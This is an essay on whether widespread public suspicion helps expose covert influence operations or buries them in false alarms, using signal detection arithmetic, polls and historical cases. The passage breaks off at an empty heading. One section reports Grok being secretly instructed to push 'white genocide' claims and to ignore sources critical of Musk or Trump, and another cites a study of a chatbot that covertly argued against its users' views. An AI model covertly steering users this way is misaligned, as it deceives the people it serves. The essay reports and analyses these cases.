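# Would a suspicious public detect covert AI influence, or bury the evidence in false alarms?

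## What detecting covert influence involves, and why false alarms matter

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to change opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. States, politicians and marketing firms run such operations, mostly through social media accounts under invented names. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has removed hundreds of these networks since it began reporting on them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists 81 countries of origin, led by Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). These figures cover only the networks Meta caught, and nobody has a count of the others.

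Language models have made covert influence cheaper. An automated account that sounds convincingly human now costs almost nothing to produce, as Elmas notes in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026). Many people believe that bots and AI produce a large part of what they read online. Their suspicion could help expose a real campaign, because more people are looking for one. It could also hide the campaign if a correct accusation looks the same as hundreds of false ones.

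### Covert operations and their neighbours

Platforms use a narrower term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta defines it as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central. Meta removes a network because its operators lie about who they are, even if everything they post is true, and it treats foreign and domestic operators alike. The term does not cover someone who posts falsehoods under their own name.

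Open propaganda, such as a state broadcaster's, does not count as covert influence because its sponsor is in plain view. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) tracked the two separately over the first year of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, when covert Russian attempts increased while the activity of state-controlled media reportedly fell. Advertising is also open if the buyer gives a real name, though covert networks also try to buy ads while disguising their identity and location. *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) put ordinary spam and engagement farming in a lesser category because they centre on amplification, whereas a covert operation sets out to mislead people about who is speaking.

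Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has argued in Tech Policy Press that the line between overt and covert influence can blur. A commentator who posts under a real name but secretly takes money from a government is hard to classify, because the account is real but the sponsor is hidden.

Sincere opinions that happen to suit a foreign state cause the most trouble in practice. Americans are currently arguing over where to build data centres, and some people claim that China is meddling in the argument. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) discussed this claim with two specialists from Clemson University in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. A resident who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may hold the same view that a rival government would like Americans to hold, but the match doesn't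 show where the view came from. A real grievance doesn't rule out an operation either, because a foreign state can amplify a movement it did not start. The operation doesn't even need to change anyone's mind. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead aim to change what people talk about.

A bot is an account that software runs, wholly or in part. An account that posts automatic weather warnings is a bot, but it deceives nobody. A covert operation can also work without bots, for example by paying someone to post from ten invented profiles. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, note that people use the word "bot" for fake profiles and spammers as well as for fully automated accounts.

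### The four steps of detection

Detection starts when someone notices something odd. This seldom leaves a record, but Elmas found one in the server logs of Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University that scored any Twitter account from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). After filtering out bulk users, Elmas had about 1.18 million checks from September 2020 to June 2023. People tended to check an account when it was unusually active. Accounts appeared in a 1% sample of all tweets on 23.9% of the days when someone first checked them, compared with 16.5% of randomly chosen days. A name followed by a long string of digits, the stereotypical sign of a bot, made little difference (9.6% of checked accounts had one, compared with 8.8% of accounts in general). Subject matter made more difference, with political, cryptocurrency and promotional accounts drawing far more than their share of checks,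 while fan accounts, which post often and repetitively, drew few. Elmas takes this to suggest that people react more to what an account advocates than to how automated it looks, but adds that Botometer's mostly English-speaking users may have come across more political accounts than K-pop ones.

Some deceptions go unreported because their victims have no reason to notice them. Meta's 2026 report describes fake animal-rescue charities whose donors expected nothing in return, so many never learned they had been defrauded.

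The next step is to identify the accounts or the system involved. This means starting from one strange post and finding related accounts by comparing which ones post the same text, at the same minute, with the same links. Members of the public sometimes manage this. Botometer let users explain their verdicts, and 26.6% of the explanations for calling an account a "cyborg" (part human, part software) cited coordination with other accounts, which a score for a single account cannot capture.

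Attribution is the finding that a particular actor is behind the operation. A set of fake accounts can look much the same from outside whether a ministry, a contractor or a teenager runs it. According to Goldstein, in a summary by CSET, some of the strongest attributions in the field appear in the reports that platforms publish after a takedown, the removal of an operation's accounts. Meta, for example, links the long-running Russian campaign known as Doppelganger to two named organisations, the Social Design Agency and the state-linked ANO Dialog. Even after the earlier steps have correctly identified the accounts as fake, an accuser can blame the wrong government. A worse error is to blame a covert actor for something that real people did openly, or that never happened.

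Last, other people have to believe the finding, which was a serious problem after Russia interfered in the 2016 U.S. election. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Perceptions of Russian Interference in U.S. Elections* cites a Pew survey from September 2018 in which nearly 85% of Democrats, but only 34% of Republicans, thought that Special Counsel Robert Mueller was conducting a fair investigation. The partisan gap was widest among people who claimed to know the most about the investigation. The article also presents an online survey of 993 people from February 2019, in which nearly 70% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans believed that Russian propaganda had helped to sway the result. That sample leaned Democratic and did not represent the country. Respondents could also doubt that the propaganda affected the result while accepting that the operation existed.

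People can also believe more than the evidence supports. In October 2026, an unconfirmed story circulated that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russia's bots. The Ukrainian site Texty quotes the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* (2026) ("Why people see bots where there are none"). She says the story was appealing because it described a victory over a common enemy and supported the comforting belief that one's political opponents are not real.

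A warier public plausibly helps with noticing. The value of wariness for attribution is much less clear, and at the last step it could help or hurt. Analysts measure how much an operation achieved separately from these four steps, using tools such as the Breakout Scale, which rates on six levels how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

### How suspicious the public is

The public is already very suspicious, on most measures. Public First's *The Inhuman Internet* (2026) reports a poll of 2,004 British adults in January 2026. In it, 47% said they come across AI-generated content every time they go online, 68% said they had mistaken AI content for human work and found out later, and 53% said AI had made them trust what they see online less. Tools for Humanity, which builds a system for proving that users are human, paid for the poll and has an interest in the answers. American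 polls also suggest widespread suspicion, though. Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026) reports that 80% of adults polled in May 2026 said they see AI there at least sometimes, and 20% said always. Talker Research found that the average respondent believed 55% of their internet interactions were with AI.

During the 2026 American midterm campaign, 43% of voters said that AI political ads had fooled them, according to *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026). That figure can include only the deceptions that people think they have discovered. In Pew Research Center polling, 64% of Americans say that social media is harming their democracy, according to *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Fagan, 2026). Across the 37 countries in the survey, the share who call social media bad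 for democracy has grown significantly since 2022, according to *Is social media bad for democracy?* (GZERO Media, 2026). *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) reports that most people think social media leads to manipulation and division, but they also credit it with informing people and giving them a political voice.

People's reported confidence in spotting AI-generated content depends on how the pollster asks. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* (2025) reports that 57% of adults are at least somewhat confident. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* reports that only 12% were confident in a Pew survey of 5,000 adults. The two results look less contradictory given that only 16% of Verasight's respondents chose "very confident".

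These surveys cover bots and AI content, and hardly touch covert operations. News reports can also blur the difference. Shortly before the November 2026 vote, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) relayed a company's claim that in the race for governor of Georgia, as many as one in four replies on X at times came from accounts the company classified as inauthentic. Accounts with signs of coordination numbered in the hundreds. A viewer who remembers "one in four" will greatly overestimate how many accounts belong to an organised campaign.

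People seem to overestimate how many social media accounts are bots. Participants in the experiments by Yan and colleagues put the share at 31.9% on average. A scholarly estimate for Twitter in 2017 was 9% to 15%, Twitter's own figure for false or spam accounts in 2021 was 5%, and even Elon Musk, who was then complaining about bots, said 20%. After participants sorted a set of profiles into humans and bots without feedback, their average estimate rose to 37.8%. The study had no control group, so some of that rise may come from asking the same question twice.

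The evidence does not support the idea that the public is sliding into conspiracy theory. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) examined four measures: belief in 46 conspiracy theories among Americans, in some cases over half a century; belief in six theories across six European countries; beliefs about which groups are plotting against "us"; and conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots, in the United States from 2012 to 2021. They found no systematic increase in any of them. Belief in particular theories fell more often than it rose, according to the summary in Scimex's *Don't tell the tinfoil hat brigade*, although the starting levels may be worrying enough. The impression of a rise is still widespread. PsyPost cites a poll in which 73% of Americans said conspiracy theories are "out of control",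 and The Conversation collected newspaper announcements of a new age of conspiracy theory from as early as 1964, with others from 1994 and 2004.

The American data on conspiracy mentality stop in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover any effect AI has had since. Suspicion of bots seems more changeable than conspiracy mentality. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, found that bot accusations on Twitter became much more common from around 2017. In Elmas's logs, cases of at least five people checking the same account on one day became about 3.6 times as frequent from October 2021, and clustered around public disputes such as Musk's with Twitter over how many bots it had.

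### One million accounts

Signal detection theory offers a way to analyze how suspicion affects the quality of accusations. Accounts vary in how much evidence they show of being covert. Covert accounts show more on average than innocent ones, but the two groups overlap because some real people behave oddly and some covert operators are careful. A reader judging an account sets a threshold, the amount of evidence needed before making an accusation. A covert account above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. An innocent account above the threshold is a false alarm.

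In this example, a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are covert. The base rate, the share of accounts that are actually covert, is 1 in 1,000. A cautious public flags 60% of the covert accounts and 10% of the innocent ones. A more suspicious public flags 80% and 25%. The table also includes a very strict public. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| | Strict | Cautious | More suspicious |
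|---|---|---|---|
| Share of covert accounts flagged | 6% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of innocent accounts flagged | 0.1% | 10% | 25% |
| Hits | 60 | 600 | 800 |
| Misses | 940 | 400 | 200 |
| False alarms | 999 | 99,900 | 249,750 |
| All accusations | 1,059 | 100,500 | 250,550 |
| Precision (share of accusations that are right) | about 1 in 18 | about 1 in 168 | about 1 in 313 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.5 | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |

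The more suspicious public catches 200 covert accounts that the cautious one misses, but it makes 150,050 extra accusations to do so, and 1 in 750 of those is right.

The bottom row of the table shows that nobody has become a better judge. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells real cases from innocent ones, however readily the judge accuses. The usual measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the average covert account and the average innocent one, in standard deviations. If the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of equal width, then

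d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the cautious public this gives 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, and for the more suspicious one 0.84 − (−0.67) = 1.51. Only the threshold has moved, from 1.28 standard deviations above the average innocent account to 0.67. Someone who looked at the hit rate alone would see a rise from 60% to 80% and conclude that suspicion had sharpened people's eyes.

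Precision is so low because innocent accounts outnumber covert ones by 999 to 1. An accusation multiplies the odds that an account is covert by the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate, which is 6 for the cautious public (60 ÷ 10) and 3.2 for the more suspicious one (80 ÷ 25). Both are far too small to offset odds of 999 to 1. For half of its accusations to be right, a public that catches 60% of covert accounts could flag no more than 600 innocent ones in the million, which would require a d′ of about 3.5.

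Accusations are much more likely to be correct when the base rate is higher. If 100,000 of the million accounts were real cases, 40% of the cautious public's accusations would be correct, and 26% of the more suspicious public's. This is one reason to treat bots and covert operations separately. Automated accounts may well make up a tenth of a platform, so a person can have a fair record at identifying bots and, using the same judgment, be wrong nearly every time about foreign agents.

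The Botometer logs allow a rough comparison with real behaviour. Of the accounts that people checked, 16.5% scored as clearly bot-like (0.8 or above) and 31.5% as clearly human-like (0.2 or below). Among accounts that at least five people had checked on a single day, the bot-like share was 28.3%. Accounts that several people check therefore seem more likely to be bots, although the tool's scores are only estimates and people may check accounts out of curiosity as much as suspicion.

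The example leaves out the fact that covert accounts come in networks, which favours the suspicious public. An investigator who confirms one account can often trace others, so a single good tip may make up for thousands of bad ones, but someone has to find it first. An investigator who opened the accusations in random order would get through about 168 before the first correct one in the cautious case, and about 313 in the suspicious case. How much this difference matters depends on how many reports investigators can check. False alarms also do harm of their own, since in the suspicious case they fall on 249,750 accounts that did nothing wrong.

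### Three views of public suspicion

One view is that public suspicion helps detection, because many wary readers notice things that a few analysts would miss, and enough of their reports are good to start a proper investigation. Another is that suspicion hides real campaigns, because true reports get lost among false ones and people stop listening. A third is that detection depends on data the public does not have, such as login records and payments, so public suspicion makes little difference either way.

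The disagreement depends on a few questions of fact. One is whether suspicion ever raises d′ or only lowers the threshold. If it only lowers the threshold, the alarm view depends on checks taking little effort and on one confirmed account leading to others. Another is how a long run of false alarms affects the people who hear them and the investigators who must decide which reports to check. The case for suspicion as camouflage requires the damage to be large. The record of exposed operations bears on all three views because it shows whether the first person to notice was a member of the public who thought something looked wrong or an analyst with access to the platform's own data.

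## The view that suspicion works as a public alarm

People who defend public suspicion mostly accept that it produces many false accusations. Some argue that these are acceptable if suspicion also catches real campaigns. Others, mainly philosophers, argue that habitually dismissing suspicions protects people who have something to hide.

### The argument from unequal costs

Manufacturers make smoke detectors oversensitive because a false alarm over burnt toast only annoys people, whereas an undetected fire can kill them. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) applies the same reasoning to conspiracy beliefs. It draws on error management theory, which concerns how to judge when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. According to the theory, "it pays to err on the side of caution", and how far to err depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

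Let p be the probability that a suspected campaign is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the accusation does harm only if it is wrong. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is therefore the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a real campaign is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%, and a rational accuser could be wrong almost 99 times out of 100.

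The formula doesn't justify unlimited suspicion, though. In the earlier example of a million accounts, 1 in 168 of the cautious public's accusations was right, so a miss would have to be about 167 times as bad as a false alarm for those accusations to be worthwhile on average. Only 1 in 750 of the more suspicious public's extra accusations was right, so a miss would have to be about 750 times as bad to justify those.

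Whether the ratio is ever that high depends partly on how the accusation is made. A private report to a platform may take a few minutes of an analyst's time. Publicly calling a real person a foreign agent does much more harm, and the accuser usually suffers none of it, so accusers have little reason to set their threshold at the level the formula gives.

It is also uncertain how much harm a missed case of covert influence would do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Karl Popper thought that conspiracies happen but few succeed, because events seldom turn out as anyone intends. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. After eight weeks, it had moved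 their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote. An effect of that size could still matter in a close election.

The formula also assumes that p changes with the evidence, but according to the Blog of the APA, conspiracy theories predict an absence of evidence in their favour, and even the presence of evidence against them. Unlike a smoke detector, which stops when the smoke clears, someone who treats a clean investigation as proof of a cover-up will never lower p.

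### Judging conspiracy theories one by one

Pigden (2007), in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, attacks the common rule that people should neither believe nor investigate conspiracy theories. He defines a conspiracy theory as any theory that posits a conspiracy, meaning a group's secret plan to influence events partly by secret means. By that definition, anyone who knows that Brutus and Cassius plotted against Caesar holds a conspiracy theory, as does anyone who accepts the standard history of the Holocaust, which the Nazis planned and partly carried out in secret. Hannah Arendt, who followed politics closely, did not hear of the extermination programme until 1943 and took another six months to regard it as proven. Anyone who applied the rule consistently would have to stop believing much of recorded history.

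Nobody applies the rule consistently, and Pigden thinks politicians use it when it suits them. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, dismissed as a conspiracy theory the allegation that George W. Bush had considered bombing the broadcaster al-Jazeera. According to Pigden, a leaked memo supported the allegation, and the British authorities were prosecuting the leakers. Pigden writes that the rule "helps conspirators, quite literally, to get away with murder".

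Particularists judge conspiracy theories case by case, while generalists treat them as suspect as a class. Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, complains that generalism "tells us what to think before we've thought about it". Dentith (2017), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, argues that the faults people find in conspiracy theorists' evidence also occur elsewhere, such as when historians select the facts that fit their account. Basham and Dentith, in *The Psychologists' Conspiracy Panic*, come closest to the idea of a public alarm. They want democracies to encourage the citizen's "gift of watchfulness", and they regard conspiracy theory as sometimes a necessary expression of it.

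Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, accepts that real conspiracies occur, such as Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, but he questions continued belief in those that investigators have not confirmed. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, people who doubted the official account asked why Timothy McVeigh, the convicted bomber, had given a motel his real name and driven away in a car without licence plates. According to one popular theory, federal agents had been watching the plotters, failed to stop them and covered up their failure. Keeley argues that to keep believing such a theory, a person must distrust more and more people and institutions. Pigden replies that most conspiracy theories require far fewer people to be lying.

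Pigden's reply applies well to covert influence, because a few dozen people can run a large network of fake accounts. Keeley's worry applies later, when the platform and outside researchers find no evidence against an accused network and the accuser concludes that they are part of the conspiracy too.

Cassam (2023), in *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, uses the term more narrowly, for theories that are speculative, amateurish and immune to counterevidence, among other faults. Cassam points out that two professional journalists with a well-placed source uncovered Watergate, a case that defenders of conspiracy theories like to cite. Cassam also discusses accusations that come with no theory, and asks what it would mean to assess a one-word tweet on its evidence. The one-word reply "bot" raises the same difficulty.

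Particularism supports a low threshold less than it appears to. If people should examine the evidence before dismissing an accusation, they should also examine it before making one, and that takes time. Scholars can study each major historical conspiracy because there are few of them, but the cautious public in the earlier example makes 100,500 accusations on a single platform.

### The CIA and the FBI

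Two American cases suit the alarm view because the government was secretly doing roughly what suspicious people thought it was doing.

In 1950 the CIA began to fund the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which organised conferences and paid for magazines, including *Encounter* in London, to win intellectuals away from communism. Critics suspected the source of the money for years but could not prove it. When the *New York Times* reported in April 1966 that the CIA had supported the Congress, George Kennan, J. Robert Oppenheimer and two other prominent supporters wrote to the paper to defend its independence.

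Financial records and insiders exposed the CIA's funding. In 1964 Wright Patman, a congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, publicly named several that passed on CIA money. Early in 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* combined foundation records with the account of Michael Wood, a former fund-raiser for the National Student Association, and showed that the CIA had been paying the association since the early 1950s. Other reporters traced the same foundations to more organisations. In May, 17 years after the Congress for Cultural Freedom was founded, Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division responsible, confirmed in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the agency had placed one agent in the Congress and another at *Encounter*. Suspicion probably helped Wood get a hearing, since an editor who thought the idea absurd would have turned him away.

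Suspicion played a larger part in the second case. From 1956 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes that disrupted political groups with informers, forged letters and anonymous smears. William Davidon, a physicist active in the peace movement around Philadelphia, suspected that the FBI was suppressing dissent and concluded that the public would need proof. On March 8, 1971, he and seven others broke into the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, took more than a thousand documents and posted copies to journalists and members of Congress. The *Washington Post* published its first story about the documents on March 24.

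One of the stolen papers bore the unexplained word COINTELPRO. NBC reporter Carl Stern sued for the files explaining it and obtained the first in December 1973. The burglars, who included a taxi driver and a professor of religion, were as amateur as any conspiracy theorist Cassam describes, but they succeeded because they had the FBI's own files.

The FBI also saw a use for suspicion. In one of the stolen documents, FBI staff recommended more interviews with dissenters, partly to persuade them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Agents also spread false evidence that loyal members were informers, so that their groups would turn on them. A more suspicious movement was easier to damage this way.

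Neither case shows how often such suspicions were right, because historians remember the accusations that documents later confirmed, and nobody counted the people whom fellow activists mistook for agents.

### Grok's "white genocide" replies

In May 2025 the public noticed a hidden instruction within hours. Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about a baseball player's salary. According to xAI, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's question.

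Users noticed that afternoon, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). That was between 6 and 15 hours after the change, depending on the time zone. CNBC reporters reproduced the replies from several accounts, and by Thursday morning Grok's answers had changed. xAI published its explanation late Thursday, more than a day and a half after the original change.

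Users did not find out who was responsible, and xAI named nobody. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* named Musk as a suspect because he had promoted similar claims and was travelling in a time zone where it was early afternoon when the change was made, but it acknowledged that there was no proof. Employees might instead have made the change to please him.

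Users also found a less obvious instruction that February, a line in the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI had made the prompt public, and the company removed the line after people pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported.

In July users complained that Grok had moved to the right, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) traced the shift to a change in the prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a later test in which the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under the different prompts that xAI had used over time. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About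 a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. The users' complaints matched the larger part of the change, but it took a systematic test to show the whole pattern.

### X's location labels

On November 21, 2025, X began showing where each account appeared to be based, according to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). Within days, users found that @MAGANationX, a self-described "Patriot Voice for We The People", was labeled "Eastern Europe (Non-EU)" and that @American was based in Pakistan, among other cases described in Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said people used the feature more than 360 million times soon after its launch, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything*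 (2025).

The accounts were exposed within days of X releasing the data. Nobody has established how long they had been posing as American before that. Americans had suspected such accounts since at least the 2016 election, but ordinary readers had no reliable way to check where an account was located.

Some location labels were wrong. Three NBC journalists found that their labels showed places they had recently visited, and the American YouTuber Hank Green's label showed Japan. Fortune (2025) reported that Bier promised "nearly 99.99%" accuracy after an update. According to TechRound, X temporarily removed the location from some accounts because its data on older accounts was poor.

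False accusations spread along with the true ones. The Israeli government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts", one of which appears to belong to a man in Gaza whose account label mentioned the United Kingdom's app store. He posted a video of himself among tents and said he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, to study in London. Laura Loomer, an influencer close to Trump, cited a single pro-Trump account "based in Turkey" to support her claim that the Muslim Brotherhood was behind hatred of Jews and of Trump's movement. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab told reporters that the labels could become "a convenient foil to dismiss any account that we disagree with".

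Even a correct location label does not show why someone is pretending to be American. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) mentioned both foreign influence campaigns and X's payments to popular accounts. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, thought most of the account holders were probably just after money, because an American influencer earns more than an Indian or Russian one.

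In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. The location label matched the claim for half of them and contradicted it for the other half. Before the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted more misleading material and more about scams and cryptocurrency than the others, but they leaned neither left nor right. Chuai and colleagues conclude that these accounts look at least as much like cross-border fraud as foreign political influence. Some mismatches are innocent, because people move abroad, travel or use a VPN, which hides their location. A reader who took every mismatch for foreign political influence would be wrong about many accounts.

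The labels led the mismatched accounts to cut their posting by 13.1% compared with the matched ones. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with no detectable change in Europe, where an American is more likely to have moved. Readers engaged with each post about as much as before, and replies that called out a false location became more common but remained rare. Chuai and colleagues suggest that many readers never saw the label, since it appears on the profile page and not beside each post. The account holders may have posted less because they feared exposure, even though it was rare, which gives the alarm view some support.

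The labels were most useful to someone who already had a well-founded suspicion. Linvill and his colleagues had long believed that Iran ran certain accounts posing as British citizens with opinions on Scottish independence. When Linvill looked one up, its label read "Connected via Iran Android App". The labels can also endanger people who aren't impostors, and Human Rights Watch warns that they expose users to repression by governments abroad.

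### Whether the public catches only crude manipulation

Grok's replies in May were so strange that suspicion hardly mattered. Someone who trusted xAI completely would still have noticed an answer about baseball that turned into one about South Africa. In signal detection terms, the evidence was above almost any threshold, so lowering the threshold could have added very little to detection. Platformer expected later interventions to be more subtle and more relevant to the conversation.

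In the less obvious cases, people needed a readable prompt, a repeated test, a location label or a stolen file in addition to the messages themselves. Suspicion helped because it led someone to look, and it helped most when there was evidence to find and a way to obtain it.

A defender of the alarm view can answer that crude manipulation is the kind that matters. The experiment by Velez and colleagues partly supports this. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise its subject more often or argue harder, which would make the effort easier to notice. Users rated even the restrained covert chatbot as slightly more biased than an ordinary one, but they knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

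That trade-off applies to a chatbot whose owner changes its instructions. A network of fake accounts can avoid it by dividing a message among hundreds of profiles, none of which has to behave oddly. The evidence is then in the connections between the accounts, which a reader can't see from one reply.

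## The view that suspicion hides the real campaign

When Olga Belogolova was analysing Russian influence operations at Facebook in 2017, policymakers and others sent her what they believed were Russian campaigns. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts*, that most of the time she found ordinary domestic conversations, such as a hashtag with no foreign government behind it. She gives no count, so we don't know what share of the reports were correct. Still, each false alarm took time she could have spent on a real network, which is the simplest way suspicion can hide a campaign.

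In May 2024 Belogolova and three other specialists published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that exaggerating influence operations helps the people who run them. Her co-authors were Thomas Rid, who wrote a history of disinformation; Lee Foster, a former analyst at the security company Mandiant; and Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### The case against exaggeration

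All four have worked on exposing covert operations and think that work is worth doing, but they object to reactions that are out of proportion to the threat. Rid says Americans almost entirely ignored Russian interference before the November 2016 election, then overstated it within about a year. He thinks both mistakes help the adversary, because people who have never heard of influence operations are easier to influence, while people who see them everywhere credit Russia with power it doesn't have and stop believing that their fellow citizens mean what they say.

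One of their examples is a false story that advisers to Ukraine's president had bought two yachts for $75 million. J. D. Vance, then a senator, told a crowd about a Ukrainian yacht in July 2023. About five months later, a front for Russian intelligence took up the rumour and published the story, and an American congresswoman linked to the article. This made it look as if Republicans were repeating Russian propaganda. Anyone who credited the Russian operation with inventing the story was wrong about its origin, even though the operation was real.

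Rid also describes a financial incentive to exaggerate. Contractors in Moscow overstate their influence to the people who pay them, and he says firms around Washington have the same incentive when they describe the threat. Published claims are therefore likely to exaggerate an operation's effects.

Looking for foreigners can also draw attention away from domestic operators. The USC Election Cybersecurity Initiative (2021) quotes a Facebook report that locals, including political parties, campaigns and private firms, ran about half of the operations the company had removed since 2017. The Atlantic's *The Bigger Threat Was Always Domestic* adds that treating online disinformation as a national security problem encourages blunt remedies, such as new speech regulations and internet shutdowns.

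Much of the case rests on evidence that covert operations achieve little. In *Inside Job*, Frye (2020) complains of a "denominator problem" in reports about the 2016 election. Russian bots tweeted 2.1 million times before the election, but Frye estimates that these made up 0.05% of the election-related tweets people viewed. Russian operators also used two invented groups to stage opposing protests in Houston, which drew 60 people in total. In *From Panic to Policy*, Wilde cites a study that found no significant link between seeing Russian content in 2016 and later changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Brookings' *Are concerns about digital disinformation and elections overblown* (2024) found little evidence that AI-enabled foreign influence had meaningfully affected any election result by then.

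These findings suggest that the alarm was out of proportion, but not that it did damage. The four support the second claim with examples and reasoning but no measurements. Wilde writes only that outsized fears "may prove equally corrosive" to trust in institutions.

### Perception hacking

A week before the 2020 U.S. election, Gleicher (2020), Facebook's head of security policy, called this kind of damage "perception hacking" in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*. He defined it as an attempt to exploit people's expectation of widespread interference so that operators seem more influential than they are. He connected it to better detection, since operators whose accounts keep getting removed have little time to build an audience but don't need one to frighten people who already expect interference.

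One network that Facebook removed that month fits the description. Its Iranian operators had emailed people unsubstantiated claims that they had hacked American voting systems. Very few accounts followed them, about 120 on Facebook and 700 on Instagram.

The best-documented case comes from the 2018 midterm elections. On November 5, the day before the vote, Facebook removed a set of accounts after a tip from U.S. law enforcement. Around the same time, a website appeared in the name of the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg company whose employees had posed as Americans during the 2016 campaign. The site's creators claimed to run thousands of fake accounts that could sway the results, and they listed nearly a hundred Instagram accounts as proof. The site also had an election countdown and, according to Belogolova, a message in capital letters telling Americans they were powerless.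 She also says the site's address combined "USA" with the agency's initials, and its registration led to a company U.S. prosecutors had already indicted.

The Washington Times (2018) reported that Facebook had already blocked several of the listed accounts and that it banned the others when law enforcement pointed them out. On election day, while the site displayed boasts about its power, U.S. Cyber Command disrupted the agency's internet access, according to unnamed officials cited in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Disrupted Russian Trolls on Day of November Election*.

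A real covert operation existed behind the boast, but the website greatly exaggerated its size and effect. Facebook's final count was 99 Instagram accounts, 36 Facebook accounts and six pages, and about 1.25 million people followed at least one of them, according to *#TrollTracker* (2018), an analysis by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab. Some of the accounts were still building an audience with celebrity fan pages and harmless pictures.

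The confession was hard to rely on for attribution because whoever wrote it plainly wanted the credit, and DFRLab advised caution about it. Facebook at first said only that the accounts "may have been connected" to the agency, but in a later report it attributed the operation to the agency outright.

The episode shows that operators try perception hacking, but not whether it works. Neither Facebook nor DFRLab measured whether the website made anyone trust the vote less. Belogolova notes that a number of Americans distrusted their elections by 2020, but that distrust has many other possible causes. The 2018 operators pointed at their own accounts, so perception hacking doesn't directly hide a campaign. It could do so indirectly, by adding loud false alarms to those the public already raises.

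People can also produce the effect without an operator's help. Rid said in WHYY's *A 'perception hack'* (2020) that "we do it unintentionally to ourselves most of the time". That year, reports that Russian and Iranian groups had obtained American voter data sounded ominous, but the data were publicly available, as the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz explained in the same piece.

Companies that publish takedowns therefore have to warn people without frightening them. Before the 2022 midterms, Meta warned of perception hacking but said it had found no covert networks specifically targeting the vote, Good Morning America reported. Belogolova says one aim of Meta's regular reports was to make the subject boring. Her team also pointed out when an operation had reached few people or its operators were bad at their jobs. Rid would go further and sometimes ignore operations that had no clear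 impact.

### The liar's dividend

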